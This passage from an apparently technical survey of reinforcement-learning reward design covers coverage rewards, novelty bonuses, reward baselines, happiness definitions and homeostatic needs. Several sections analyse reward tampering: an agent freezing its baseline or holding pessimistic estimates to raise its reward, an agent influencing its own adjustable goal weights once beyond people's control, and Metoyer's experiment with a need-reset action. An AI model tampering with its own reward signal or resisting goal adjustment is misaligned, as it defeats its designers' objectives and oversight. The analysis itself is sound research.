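A visit count treats two neighbouring spots as unrelated, even if the agent sees almost the same thing from both. Submodular rewards take the overlap into account. Let F(A) be the total reward for a set of visited states A. F is submodular if, whenever A is part of a larger set B and v is a state outside B,

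F(A with v) − F(A) ≥ F(B with v) − F(B).

A new state's marginal gain is the amount it adds to the value of the list of visits. This gain never increases as the list grows.

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of nine cells. From each position it sees its own cell and the two beside it, and it gets a reward of 1 for each cell it sees for the first time.

| Position | Gain as first position | Gain after visiting 2 | Gain after visiting 2 and 5 |
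|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, prove that coverage rewards like this one are always submodular. If a cell is new after a list of visits, it was also new after any shorter part of that list, so the gain from adding a given visit never increases as the list grows.

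An agent that walks from position 2 to position 8 earns 3 and then 1 for each of six steps, a total of 9. If it stands at position 2 for the same seven time steps, it earns 3. An ordinary reward that gave 3 for the view at each time step would total 21 either way, so the agent would have no reason to walk.

Submodular rewards can't express every history-based goal. The earlier reward of 10 for visiting A and then B isn't submodular, because visiting B adds nothing on its own but adds 10 after A. A coverage reward also has a maximum, so the agent earns nothing more once it has seen all nine cells.

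### Learning from marginal gains

*Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues, 2023) introduced SubPO, a training method for these rewards. It builds on policy gradients, which raise the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected and lower the probability of the others. SubPO credits each action with the sum of the marginal gains that follow it, minus a baseline for the total the agent could expect.

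Suppose the corridor agent visits positions 2, 3 and 4 and then stays at 4. The gains are 3, 1, 1 and 0. Before the baseline is subtracted, the move to 3 gets a credit of 2, the move to 4 gets 1 and staying gets 0. A method using only the final total would credit all three choices with 5 and would need many more runs to separate the choices that helped from those that didn't. The gains telescope, like the changes in value in the previous section, but their sum is the value of everything the agent has covered, so it still depends on the route.

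Prajapat and colleagues compared SubPO with the same training method using an additive reward, which gave the full value of a state on every visit. In a simulated survey of gorilla nests, the additive agent flew its drone to an area with many nests and stayed there. With the additive reward, a car rewarded for covering a racetrack stopped near the start, and a simulated four-legged robot learned to stand still. Agents trained with SubPO surveyed the nests, drove round the track and walked. These results are the closest experimental match to the three-room problem, because the two methods differed only in how they rewarded repeated coverage.

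SubPO did not always need memory. On the gorilla survey, a version that used only the current state did as well as one that used the whole history, and learned from fewer samples. In a building with two rooms joined by a corridor, however, the version without memory explored mainly one room, while the version with memory learned to visit the other.

### Why the best route is hard to find

Finding the best plan under a submodular reward includes the known hard problem of choosing a route of limited length that covers as much as possible. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, unless a standard assumption in complexity theory is false, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result in every case, even when nothing is random. Keeping a record of visited states doesn't help because there are too many possible records, as in the 20-room building.

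Better guarantees exist in special cases. If the agent can jump from any state to almost any other in one step, a variant of the method gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best return. Another guarantee depends on the curvature c, which measures how far a state's gain can fall:

c = 1 − (smallest later gain ÷ gain as the first state), using the state with the lowest ratio.

SubPO with a separate setting for each state then earns at least a fraction 1 − c of the best return. This guarantee weakens as the reward discourages repetition more strongly. For the 1/√N bonus over 100 steps, the smallest gain is 0.1, so the guarantee is 10 per cent. In the corridor, position 3 can become worthless, so c = 1 and the guarantee is zero.

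A later paper, *Global Reinforcement Learning* (De Santi, Prajapat and Krause, 2024), takes another approach to the search, turning the problem into a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems. Its algorithm starts from any run and gives each state a fixed reward equal to its marginal gain relative to that run. The sum of these rewards along a run equals the run's true value if it is the current run, and never exceeds the true value if it is any other. A new run that scores higher than the current one under the fixed rewards therefore also has a higher true value. The algorithm solves the ordinary problem, recalculates the gains and repeats.

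In a task about choosing where to take measurements on a grid of 400 states, this method came close to the best possible result and performed about as well as SubPO. It also handles rewards for combinations of states, such as atoms that work well together in a molecule. But it assumes the agent already knows how the world responds to its actions, and when outcomes are partly random, an individual round can make the plan worse.

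*Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph* (Anand, Banerjee and Ali, 2025) kept policy gradients but removed redundant states from each run before calculating the update. With this method, the walking robot covered 2,636 units of ground, compared with 2,612 for SubPO, a gain of less than 1 per cent. Gains on four smaller tasks ranged from 2 to 42 per cent. The largest gain came from a task in which repeated coverage still earned reward, so it is weak evidence about discouraging repetition.

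### Penalising cycles

*Cyclophobic Reinforcement Learning* (Wagner, Arndt et al., 2023) uses a penalty instead of a shrinking bonus. Whenever the agent returns to a situation that already occurred in the episode, the action that led back there gets a penalty of 1. The penalty is the same for every return, and it adds up if the agent keeps making the same mistake.

A bonus and a penalty can guide early learning differently. Under a 1/√N bonus, the first action the agent tries gets a positive reward, so the agent may prefer it to actions it has never tried. A penalty makes an action that led in a circle look worse than untried ones, so the agent tries those sooner.

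The agent also checks for cycles in five views of its surroundings, from a nine-by-nine area down to the two cells nearest to it. If it walks into a wall, the smallest view stays the same, which counts as a cycle. That view looks the same at every wall, so the agent does not have to learn separately at each one not to walk into it.

Wagner and colleagues tested this on grid worlds with keys, doors and distant goals. Starting from scratch, their agent learned much faster than its competitors in three of six worlds. It struggled in the others, partly because it treated objects of different colours as unrelated. When all objects were the same colour, it solved two larger key-and-corridor worlds using fewer samples than NovelD, a leading exploration method of the time. In a river-crossing task from a more complex game, it was the only agent tested that learned to succeed. Each result came from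 three training runs.

The penalty was meant to help the agent find the goal, where the tasks ended. As with the heavy revisit penalty in the previous section, an agent that received only penalties would do best to end the episode early. Curiosity bonuses can have the opposite effect. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) found that agents rewarded only for surprising observations learned to avoid dying in video games, because death sent them back to the familiar start.

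### Noise that always looks new

Most realistic worlds have too many states to keep a count of visits to each one, so researchers often use prediction error to measure novelty. A neural network predicts what the agent will see after its next action, and the agent gets more reward when the prediction is worse. The error usually falls as a place becomes familiar, so it can roughly substitute for a visit count.

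Prediction error fails as a substitute when the outcome is random. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 no matter how long the agent has watched. An agent rewarded for prediction error could watch forever, like the knowledge-seeking agents that stayed on the random reward tile. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

Burda and colleagues tested how a television affected an agent that had to cross a maze of nine rooms to reach a goal. Without the television, the agent never reached the goal when it was rewarded only there, but with a curiosity bonus it usually learned to reach the goal every time. Adding the television and an action that changed the channel at random slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training.

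Exact counts help only if the television has few pictures. With 1,000 equally likely pictures, the agent needs about 100,000 channel changes before the 1/√N bonus for each picture falls to about 0.1, compared with 100 visits for a single room. If no picture ever repeats, the bonus stays at 1.

A popular alternative, random network distillation (RND), trains one network to copy the output of another, whose settings are random and fixed. The agent's bonus is the copying error, which is larger for unfamiliar observations. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested RND in a maze where the agent could watch television anywhere, and found that the agent received the highest bonuses for watching television. Adding a memory of past surprises reduced this effect. Of the bonus methods tested, only RND with this memory did better than an agent with no bonus.

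The problem persisted in 2025, when *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* found that an RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the television room as an agent trained to reach specified goals. The noise lowered the RND agent's success rate by about 11 per cent and the goal-trained agent's by about 8 per cent. The RND agent covered 91 per cent of the possible states, compared with 36 per cent for the goal-trained agent. But the count treated different television pictures as different states, so the RND agent's high coverage partly reflected its distraction by the television.

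*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) calls reliable exploration around such noise an open problem, and proposes rewarding the agent for improvement in its predictions instead of for prediction error. Random pictures bring no lasting improvement, so they bring no reward. But an agent rewarded this way has no reason to explore once it has nothing left to learn, like the knowledge-seeking agent that ended up wandering at random.

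### What counts as the same state

A clock can make a world look new at every step, just as a television can. In *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested NovelD in a game that displayed a running count of time steps. The count made every observation in an episode unique, so every visit looked like a first visit and the method failed completely. A household robot would have the same problem if it could see a wall clock or trees moving outside a window.

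One remedy is to count only selected features. When Henaff and colleagues counted the agent's positions, the agent solved a task that involved crossing several rooms but failed one that required a magic item. When they counted the game's text messages, such as "you see a key", it failed the first task and solved the second. The choice of feature mattered just as much in the later comparison of lifetime and episode counts. On rooms with a new map every episode, the agent scored 0.00 with a lifetime count of positions and 0.99 with a lifetime count of messages. Opening a door produces the same message on every map, whereas the goal's position changes.

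The 2022 method, called E3B, avoids exact matches. It describes each state by a list of numbers φ (phi) and calculates

bonus = φᵀC⁻¹φ, where C = (sum of φφᵀ over earlier states in the episode) + λI.

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps C invertible. If each state has its own coordinate, the bonus is roughly 1/N. Otherwise, the bonus depends on how well earlier states cover the same direction.

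Suppose the agent has seen the state (1, 0) three times and λ = 0.1. A fourth visit earns 1/3.1, or about 0.32. Visiting the similar state (0.9, 0.1) instead earns about 0.36, although an exact count would treat that state as new. Visiting (0, 1), which has nothing in common with (1, 0), earns 10.

The numbers in φ come from a network that learns to infer which action the agent took between two observations. Recording clocks and trees helps little with this, since they don't depend on the agent's actions. E3B set a new record across 16 tasks from the same game. But this filter can fail if the agent holds the TV remote, because changing channels is an action with visible results. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this weakness of features learned from actions. The filter may also discard something important that the agent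 can't affect immediately.

A measure of similarity that is too fine rewards trivial changes, such as the 0.001 difference between values in the previous section, while a coarser one may leave real discoveries unrewarded. For example, a materials laboratory that treated all alloys of the same two metals as one state would stop rewarding new proportions, even if one of the new alloys had unusual properties.

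### Rewarding language models for different answers

When a language model is trained on mathematics, it makes several attempts at each question, and a program usually checks them. As with the computer tasks in the previous section, the model learns nothing from a question when all its attempts earn the same reward. A bonus for unusual answers could lead it to try other approaches.

Exact counts help little here because two long answers almost never match word for word. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) therefore applies the elliptical bonus to a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Count Counts* (2025) uses a neural network to estimate counts and filters out variation irrelevant to the task. In mathematics without external tools, for example, it ignores any Python code in an answer, so the model can't earn a bonus by adding code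 that never runs.

Other designs limit the bonus for novelty. *CDE* (2025) rewards a model for answers that the model itself finds surprising, but warns that an unlimited bonus may encourage strange, low-quality text. It caps the bonus at a fraction of the size of the ordinary reward, so an answer with a reward of 0 gets no bonus.

Two designs from 2026 pay only for novelty in correct answers:

- *ExTra* (2026) keeps a memory of earlier answers to each question and pays for correct ones that differ from them. It adds the bonus after adjusting the rewards for the average and spread within each group of attempts. Otherwise, in a group where every answer was correct, the adjustment would magnify even tiny differences in novelty.
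- *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) measures how unusual an answer is to a frozen earlier copy of the model, and limits the bonus to 20 per cent of the maximum ordinary reward. Since the copy never changes, repeating an unusual answer doesn't make it look familiar. The answer loses its advantage only when the other correct attempts in the group become equally unusual.

Requiring a correct answer stops the model from earning novelty bonuses for new but wrong answers. This requirement doesn't help with questions the model never solves, so *ExTra* has a separate procedure for those. It also doesn't guarantee that a rewarded answer uses a different method. A model could present the same algebra in new words, and whether that earns a bonus depends on how well the similarity measure ignores wording.

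*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) separates exploration from the training of the final model, called the student. Its novelty signal is a version of RND that uses the language model's hidden states. Even with a very large weight on novelty, the student outperformed the original model. This suggests that the separation protects the student from a badly chosen weight, but a comparison with the original model can't show how much of the improvement came from the novelty bonus.

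Designers can also reward variety without measuring similarity, by scoring a group of attempts on its best result. This reward is submodular, since a second answer with the same score adds nothing. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two strategies. One almost always scores 0.5, and the other scores 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The expected best score from two attempts is about 0.5 if both use the safe strategy, about 0.44 if both use the risky one, and about 0.63 if one attempt uses each.

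An agent that makes its attempts in sequence can do slightly better still if it takes its best score so far into account, as with the rewards for new records in the previous section. However, *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* proves that learning to maximise the best of k attempts can take about k times as many samples as ordinary reinforcement learning. Once one attempt has earned the top score, the others can't increase the reward, so this objective gives a model no reason to look for a second proof of a theorem it has already proved.

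## Measuring reward against past experience

After a gain or a loss, people's happiness tends to drift back towards its usual level, an effect psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. For example, people who move to a better house usually enjoy it for a while and then get used to it. A designer can build a similar effect into an agent by rewarding it for the difference between the reward it receives and the reward it has come to expect. An agent used to rewards of 5 then gets less from another 5 in any state, whereas a visit count lowers the reward only for a particular state.

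### A baseline that catches up

The simplest expectation is a moving average. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, update it after every step:

new baseline = old baseline + β × (reward − old baseline)

β (beta), a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the baseline moves. The agent's net reward is the reward minus the old baseline. Suppose the agent stays in room C, the baseline starts at 0 and β = 0.5.

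| Step in C | Reward | Baseline | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.38 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.69 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 5 | 4.84 | 0.16 |

The shrinking net reward can temporarily drive a short-sighted agent out of C. Suppose all three rooms are connected, and the agent always picks the room that gave the highest net reward on its latest visit. It remembers 1 for A and 3 for B, from visits when the baseline was 0. After two steps in C it remembers 2.5 for C, so it tries B. But the baseline has risen to 3.75, so B gives −0.75 and the agent returns to C. Two steps later it tries A, which gives −3.59. From then on it stays in C, where the net reward approaches 0 but never becomes negative.

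The baseline does make the agent quicker to leave when its reward falls. If C's reward later drops from 5 to 4, the agent's net reward is −1, below the −0.75 it remembers for B, so it tries B again. Without a baseline, it would compare 4 with the 3 it remembers for B and stay with C.

The drawback is that a good, stable situation gradually stops being rewarding. C still gives 5, but by the sixth step the net reward is only 0.16, too little to offset even a small per-step penalty that the baseline leaves out. The effect of a bad situation fades in the same way. If C's reward dropped permanently to 0, the agent's net reward would be about −5, then −2.5, then −1.25, and would soon be close to 0.

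An agent that plans ahead and knows how the baseline moves doesn't leave C at all. Let G be the original return, b₀ the starting baseline and B the discounted sum of all the baselines. The update rule gives B = b₀ + γ[(1 − β)B + βG]. Solving for B and subtracting it from G gives

new return = [(1 − γ)G − b₀] / (1 − γ + γβ).

With γ = 0.9, β = 0.5 and b₀ = 0, every plan keeps about 18 per cent of its original return, so the best plan stays the same. Setting β = 1 gives the earlier rule that rewarded changes in value.

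Naik and colleagues use the baseline only to make learning easier. In one example, three states have values of about 101, 99 and 100 when γ = 0.99. Subtracting the average reward brings these to about 1, −1 and 0, which removes the large shared constant and leaves the differences that matter for choosing. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested a version of this method on simulated robots and found average improvements ranging from about 9 to 158 per cent.

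### Expectations and aspirations

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked why people habituate and compare at all, if both make them miserable. They gave simulated agents the reward

f = w₁ × Objective + w₂ × Expect + w₃ × Compare,

with weights between 0 and 1.

- Objective is r, the reward from the task itself.
- Expect is r − Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the agent's current estimate of its return from taking action a in state s.
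- Compare is r − ρ, where ρ (rho) is an aspiration level, a standard that the designer supplies.

Expect sets the reward from one step against an estimate that covers the whole future, so it eventually becomes negative in many environments.

The agents use Q-learning, which moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. In a world without chance, once the estimates stop changing, the learning rule rearranges to

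Q(s, a) = [(w₁ + w₂ + w₃)r − w₃ρ] / (1 + w₂) + [γ / (1 + w₂)] × best Q in the next state.

The Expect term therefore acts like a lower discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a weight of 0.1 lowers the effective discount factor to 0.9, and a weight of 1 lowers it to about 0.5. The Compare term subtracts a constant, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged. A fully trained agent in an unchanging world still settles, though a large weight on Expect could change where it settles.

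### What the simulations found

The main test was a seven-by-seven grid with walls. One square held food worth 1 per step, a few others held poison worth −1 or were very hard to leave, and one move in ten was random. In the simplest version the agent could stay on the food, so the ideal behaviour was to find it and stay there.

Dubey and colleagues searched 1,330 combinations of weights, along with a range of aspiration levels, and tuned the learning rate and how often agents acted at random. They scored every agent on task reward alone, averaged over 100 grids, and reported the best agent of each type. The baseline was the best agent with only the Objective term.

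| Grid | Steps | Objective only | Expect only | Compare only | Expect and Compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put, agent may stay on it | 2,500 | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Food stays put, each visit moves the agent elsewhere | 12,500 | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 5,000 | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

In the first grid, the Compare agent fell about 400 short of 2,500, and the Objective agent fell about 1,180 short. Part of the gap may arise because the search covered about twenty times as many Compare-only reward functions as Objective-only ones, with one set for each aspiration level. However, the larger number of options is unlikely to explain a doubling.

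A row of four squares with food at the far end shows why comparison helps. With ρ = 0.95, every empty square gives the Compare agent a reward of −0.95. The agent then values the square it has just tried less than the next one, which is still at 0, so it walks straight to the food. The Objective agent gets 0 everywhere until it finds the food, so it wanders at random.

With γ = 0.99, the Objective agent's estimate for the food square approaches 100, the Compare agent's approaches 5, and that of an agent with both Expect and Compare approaches 1.04. When the food moves, the Objective agent takes a long time to lower its high estimate, so it keeps waiting at the empty square, while the other two soon leave.

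It is less clear how much of this depends on comparison itself. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that subtracting a constant from every reward is equivalent to starting with higher estimates, which make everything untried look promising. For a Compare agent with ρ = 0.9, γ = 0.99 and a weight of 1, the equivalent starting estimate is 0.9/0.01 = 90. With Q-learning and a fixed aspiration level, comparison and optimistic starting estimates are algebraically equivalent. Dubey and colleagues report that comparison can't be reduced to optimistic starting estimates, but their result may reflect the particular estimates they tried.

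A test against a stronger exploration method also suggests that comparing rewards with an aspiration level made up for weak exploration, at least when the payouts stayed the same. In a task with ten slot machines whose average payouts were well spread out, the Objective agent earned 4,384 over 5,000 steps. A fixed aspiration level raised this to 4,649 and a gradually rising one to 4,796. A standard exploration method, which favours machines the agent has tried less often, earned 4,876. After a sudden reshuffle of the machines, the comparing agents did better than the standard method, which isn't designed for change.

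### When comparison did badly

Dubey and colleagues treat the combined reward f as the agent's momentary "happiness". On the four-square row, an Objective agent standing on the food gets 1 per step, and a Compare agent gets 0.05. An agent with both Expect and Compare gets only about 0.01 once it has learned what to expect. This is the hedonic treadmill, since the agent's happiness falls even though the food is still worth 1 to the designer.

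Some of this unhappiness follows from the definition, since subtracting ρ from every reward must lower f. The most successful agents tended to be moderately unhappy. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 gets 0.1 for standing in any empty square, so it is content and will probably never find the food. Very high aspirations also lowered performance. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (2025) similarly finds that moderate ambition works best in a model of agents searching for a good strategy. Agents who are always satisfied keep the first strategy they try, and agents who are never satisfied keep sampling at random, so both earn only the average.

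Dubey and colleagues found three clear failures:

- **Aversion to the goal.** On a larger grid where reaching the food sent the agent elsewhere, the Compare agent earned 103, against 130 with Expect added. In a simplified version that always returned it to the start, the agent built up such low estimates for the starting squares that it took needless detours before eating. Lowering its aspiration level by 10 per cent halfway through raised its score from 132 to 145.
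- **Similar options.** When all ten slot machines paid nearly the same, comparison brought no gain (4,786 against 4,792), but the agents were much less happy.
- **Endless escalation.** When payouts drifted constantly, a fixed aspiration level did worse than none (30,880 against 32,220). The best strategy, which earned 34,609, raised the aspiration level by 0.005 on every step. It started at 1.5 and reached about 26.5, while the agent earned about 7 per step on average, so the agent became steadily less happy.

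The right aspiration level depends on the environment, and the designer had to find it by search. The method in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) adjusts it automatically, setting each state's aspiration between an overall target and the agent's best current estimate. The agent stops exploring when its aspiration falls below the value of an available action, so it again settles as soon as the target is within reach.

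### A later test with simulated pain

Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, ran similar agents on a simpler grid without poison, with 300 runs for each reward function. When the food stayed put, the best Objective agent earned 1,859 and the best Compare agent 2,272, a smaller gain than in the original study. When the food moved, the best scores were 1,587 and 4,171, respectively. This is a partial replication because they changed the grid and searched a different range of settings.

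The reward also includes a "pain" term. The agent treats negative happiness as a sign of a hidden pain state, estimates the probability that it is in that state, and loses reward in proportion to that probability. In a "normal" version, the estimate rises and falls with events. In a "chronic" version, pain tends to persist, and negative happiness is equally likely whether or not the agent is in pain.

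With moving food, agents using Objective and Expect earned 2,371 without pain, 3,814 with normal pain and 4,215 with chronic pain. The chronic agent's well-being rose to about zero on the food and was negative elsewhere, a pattern Petrowski and Gašić compare to addiction. A simpler explanation is that the chronic agent's pain is a constant deduction, because the signs carry no information and its estimate stays at about 78 per cent. This makes the pain equivalent to a Compare term, and the agent's score is close to the Compare agent's. When Expect and Compare were already present, chronic pain raised the score by only about 1 per cent.

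### Happiness as a prediction error

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define happiness as the gap between how well things go and how well the agent expected them to go:

happiness = r + γV̂(new history) − V̂(old history)

V̂ is the agent's estimate of its future return. Suppose the agent in B expects a return of 30, moves to C and learns that C is worth 50. Its happiness is 5 + 0.9 × 50 − 30 = 20. On the next step, its happiness is 5 + 0.9 × 50 − 50 = 0, and it stays at 0 while the agent remains in C.

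Daswani and Leike split happiness into "payout", the surprise in the present reward, and "good news", the change in what the agent expects later. In their example, an airline passenger gets a free drink just before hearing that the engines have failed. The payout is positive, but the news is so bad that she is unhappy overall. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, because its only surprises come from chance and average out to zero.

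This definition also gives reason to doubt that the simulated agents are unhappy. Daswani and Leike argue that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the problem, so it shouldn't make an agent happy or unhappy. By that standard, a fixed aspiration level causes no lasting unhappiness once the agent's estimates have adjusted.

The evidence from people is inconclusive. Daswani and Leike tested their definition of happiness on data from a smartphone game with more than 18,000 players. The definition's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with reported happiness, compared with 0.59 for a model that added up rewards.

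### Whether low expectations pay

Daswani and Leike do not recommend that an agent maximise happiness, because it could do so by being pessimistic. If an agent holds V̂ at −100 for every state, staying in A, the worst of the three rooms, gives it a happiness of 1 − 90 + 100 = 11 on every step, while an agent in C with accurate expectations gets 0.

An agent can't get this benefit from a moving baseline just by choosing low rewards, because the new return rises with the original return. Avoiding good rooms to keep expectations low therefore always loses more than it gains, unless there is a loss that the baseline leaves out, as in the ratchet effect. The agent can benefit by tampering with the baseline, however. In C, with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, a baseline that starts at 0 and updates normally gives a return of about 9.1, while one frozen at 0 gives 50.

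Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that an agent choose goals by maximising prediction errors. The expected sum of future errors telescopes to V − V̂, the actual return from pursuing a goal minus the agent's estimate, which is held fixed during the calculation. A goal the agent already knows how to reach scores 0, so the agent moves on to one where it expects to improve. This addresses stagnation more directly than a baseline does, because the agent replaces the goal instead of valuing the same reward less. Gershman offers no experiments and says the idea is not yet a practical algorithm.

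Gershman also considers a mixed score, V − (1 − α)V̂, where α is the weight on ordinary return. He argues that self-deception doesn't help under this score, because an agent that made everything rewarding would come to expect it, and one that slowed its own learning would lose real value. In the three-room example with α = 0.5, an honest agent in C scores 50 − 25 = 25. If it stayed in C but kept its estimate at 0, it would score 50 without losing any real value, because it already knows to stay there. With an estimate of −40, it would score 30 even in A, more than the honest agent scores in C. Gershman's argument therefore depends on the agent being unable to choose its own estimates.

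Expectations that are too high are also a problem. Gershman notes that an agent scored this way tends to avoid information that would correct its optimism, and compares it to people at risk of Huntington's disease who underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing.

### Habituation and correctable goals

The researcher Beren Millidge sees habituation as good news for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, he points out that people's goals change throughout the day. Food matters much less after a meal than before it, and people rarely resist the change. He argues that because fairly simple brain circuits control these shifts, there must be learning algorithms whose goals an outside system can adjust while they run, without retraining.

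He suggests one way to do this, in which an agent learns a separate value for each kind of reward and the designer adjusts the weights. If the agent's current policy is worth 20 in food and 8 in rest, cutting the weight on food to a tenth immediately lowers the total from 28 to 10. The total is exact only while the policy stays the same, so an agent that changes its policy in response must relearn some of these values.

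A commenter on the post objects that adjustable weights are not special, since a designer can treat them as part of the state. Millidge notes that a utility function for such a creature must cover either its internal state or its whole history. On this view, the agent has one fixed goal that includes the weights, and it could have reasons to influence them. Another commenter adds that the adjustable weights help only while people control the agent.

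The calculations with low expectations support the second objection. An agent that judges plans by the rewards it will later receive would freeze its baseline and receive C at full strength. Millidge concedes that many people would probably remove these loops if they could, to get pleasure without building up tolerance. People may seldom do so only because they lack access to the controls, so the human example is weak evidence about an agent that can edit its own memory.

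## Needs that are relieved and grow back

Food loses value after a meal, as a reward does under habituation, but regains it a few hours later. Homeostatic rewards copy this cycle. Homeostasis is how living things keep conditions such as temperature and blood sugar near a healthy level. A homeostatic agent has internal needs that grow with time, and it earns reward by reducing them.

### Relief as a reward

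The idea comes from neuroscience. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, defined reward as the fulfilment of a physiological need. Each need has a set point, which is its ideal level, and the drive D measures how far the agent is from its set points. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) gives the general formula, which is, apart from a scaling constant,

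reward = drive before the step − drive after the step.

Suppose room A has food, room C has water, and the rooms give no other reward. Hunger and thirst each grow by 1 per step, up to 10, and fall to 0 in the room that relieves them. The drive is hunger squared plus thirst squared. An agent that walks back and forth has this experience:

| Step | Room | Hunger | Thirst | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
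| 0 | A | 0 | 2 | 4 | |
| 1 | B | 1 | 3 | 10 | −6 |
| 2 | C | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | B | 3 | 1 | 10 | −6 |
| 4 | A | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

With γ = 0.9, walking back and forth forever returns about −3.2. Staying in A returns about −62, because thirst climbs to 10 and stays there. No single room meets both needs, so the agent has to keep moving.

This is the change rule from "Penalising a return to earlier values", with the negative of the drive as the value. By the same algebra, maximising reward means minimising the discounted total of the agent's later drives. Keramati and Gutkin prove this equivalence between seeking reward and seeking physiological stability.

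Under the earlier change rule, the agent climbed to the best value and stopped. Here it can't stop, because its needs grow wherever it stands. But the need levels add only finitely many states, so an agent with a fixed rule still ends up in a loop, which here has four steps.

### Why bounded needs looked safe

Homeostatic rewards also appeal to people who worry about extreme maximisation. Rewarding an agent for relieving its hunger, rather than for each unit of food, removes its reason to collect food without end, because it has nothing more to gain once its needs are met.

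In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) penalises excess as well as shortage. If the ideal food level is 20, 15 and 25 are equally bad. Pihlakas argues that bounded goals lower the stakes of optimisation and so reduce the incentive for extreme actions. Having several needs should also help, since plenty of food doesn't make up for a lack of water.

The bound limits the reward, but an agent may still find an easier way to collect it. Suppose the agent in A could set its hunger and thirst to 0 by pressing a button. If it stayed in A and pressed the button on every step, its drive would fall from 4 to 0 and remain there. Its return would be 4, the highest possible, so the best plan would be to stay in A and never drink. The small size of the reward doesn't prevent this, because nothing else in that world gives a higher return.

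### Two tasks, three needs and a reset action

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a case in which something else does pay more. The agents had an outside task as well as needs, and some could reset their needs at will. Both tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds:

- In DoorKey, the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal square, within 640 steps.
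- In KeyCorridor, it picks up a key, unlocks a door and picks up a ball, within 270 steps.

The agent receives a reward of 1 − 0.9t/T if it succeeds on step t of a possible T, and zero if it fails. It sees only a seven-by-seven area in front of it.

The three needs are to explore, to grasp and to open. Each lies between 0 and 1, starts every episode at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount g per step. Each view that is new in the episode lowers the need to explore by 0.1. In DoorKey, picking something up sets the need to grasp to 0, and opening or closing a door sets the need to open to 0. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Ignoring growth, at the start of an episode picking up the key would lower the drive by 0.25, and a new view would lower it by 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09.

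MiniGrid gives agents seven actions, one of which normally does nothing in these tasks. In the runs with a reset, that action set all three needs to 0, so an agent that used it was tampering with the information its reward depends on.

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO for two million steps per run. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time over the last tenth of training. In some runs, Metoyer left out advantage normalisation, which rescales each small batch of training signals to a standard size.

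After one exploratory round, Metoyer ran four more, setting the predictions for each before its test runs. From the third round on, Metoyer also recorded a hash of the file of predictions and scoring rules, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits it. Readers can check that the published files match these hashes, but they have only Metoyer's account of when the hashes were made.

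### What the reset did

The table shows how many of 20 runs solved the task in each setting. Runs with and without the reset used the same random seeds.

| Task | Growth per step | Normalisation | With reset | Without reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 1 | 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 0 | 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 1 | 11 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 0 | 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 0 | 20 |

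Agents with the reset solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

With normalisation on, agents trained only on the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding needs that grew by 1/160 per step raised this to 20, and adding the reset as well lowered it to 1. Needs that the agent could satisfy by itself were therefore worse than no needs. With normalisation off, the task reward alone produced no successes, so adding needs could not lower the count further.

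The agents with the reset kept choosing actions almost at random instead of pressing it all the time. An agent choosing uniformly among seven actions would press the reset on about 14 per cent of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6 to 10 per cent of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27 per cent when needs grew quickly. In DoorKey, they picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent, and episodes usually ran close to the time limit. Metoyer concludes that it is safer to say that PPO failed to learn the task than that it learned to tamper.

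### Why solving still pays more

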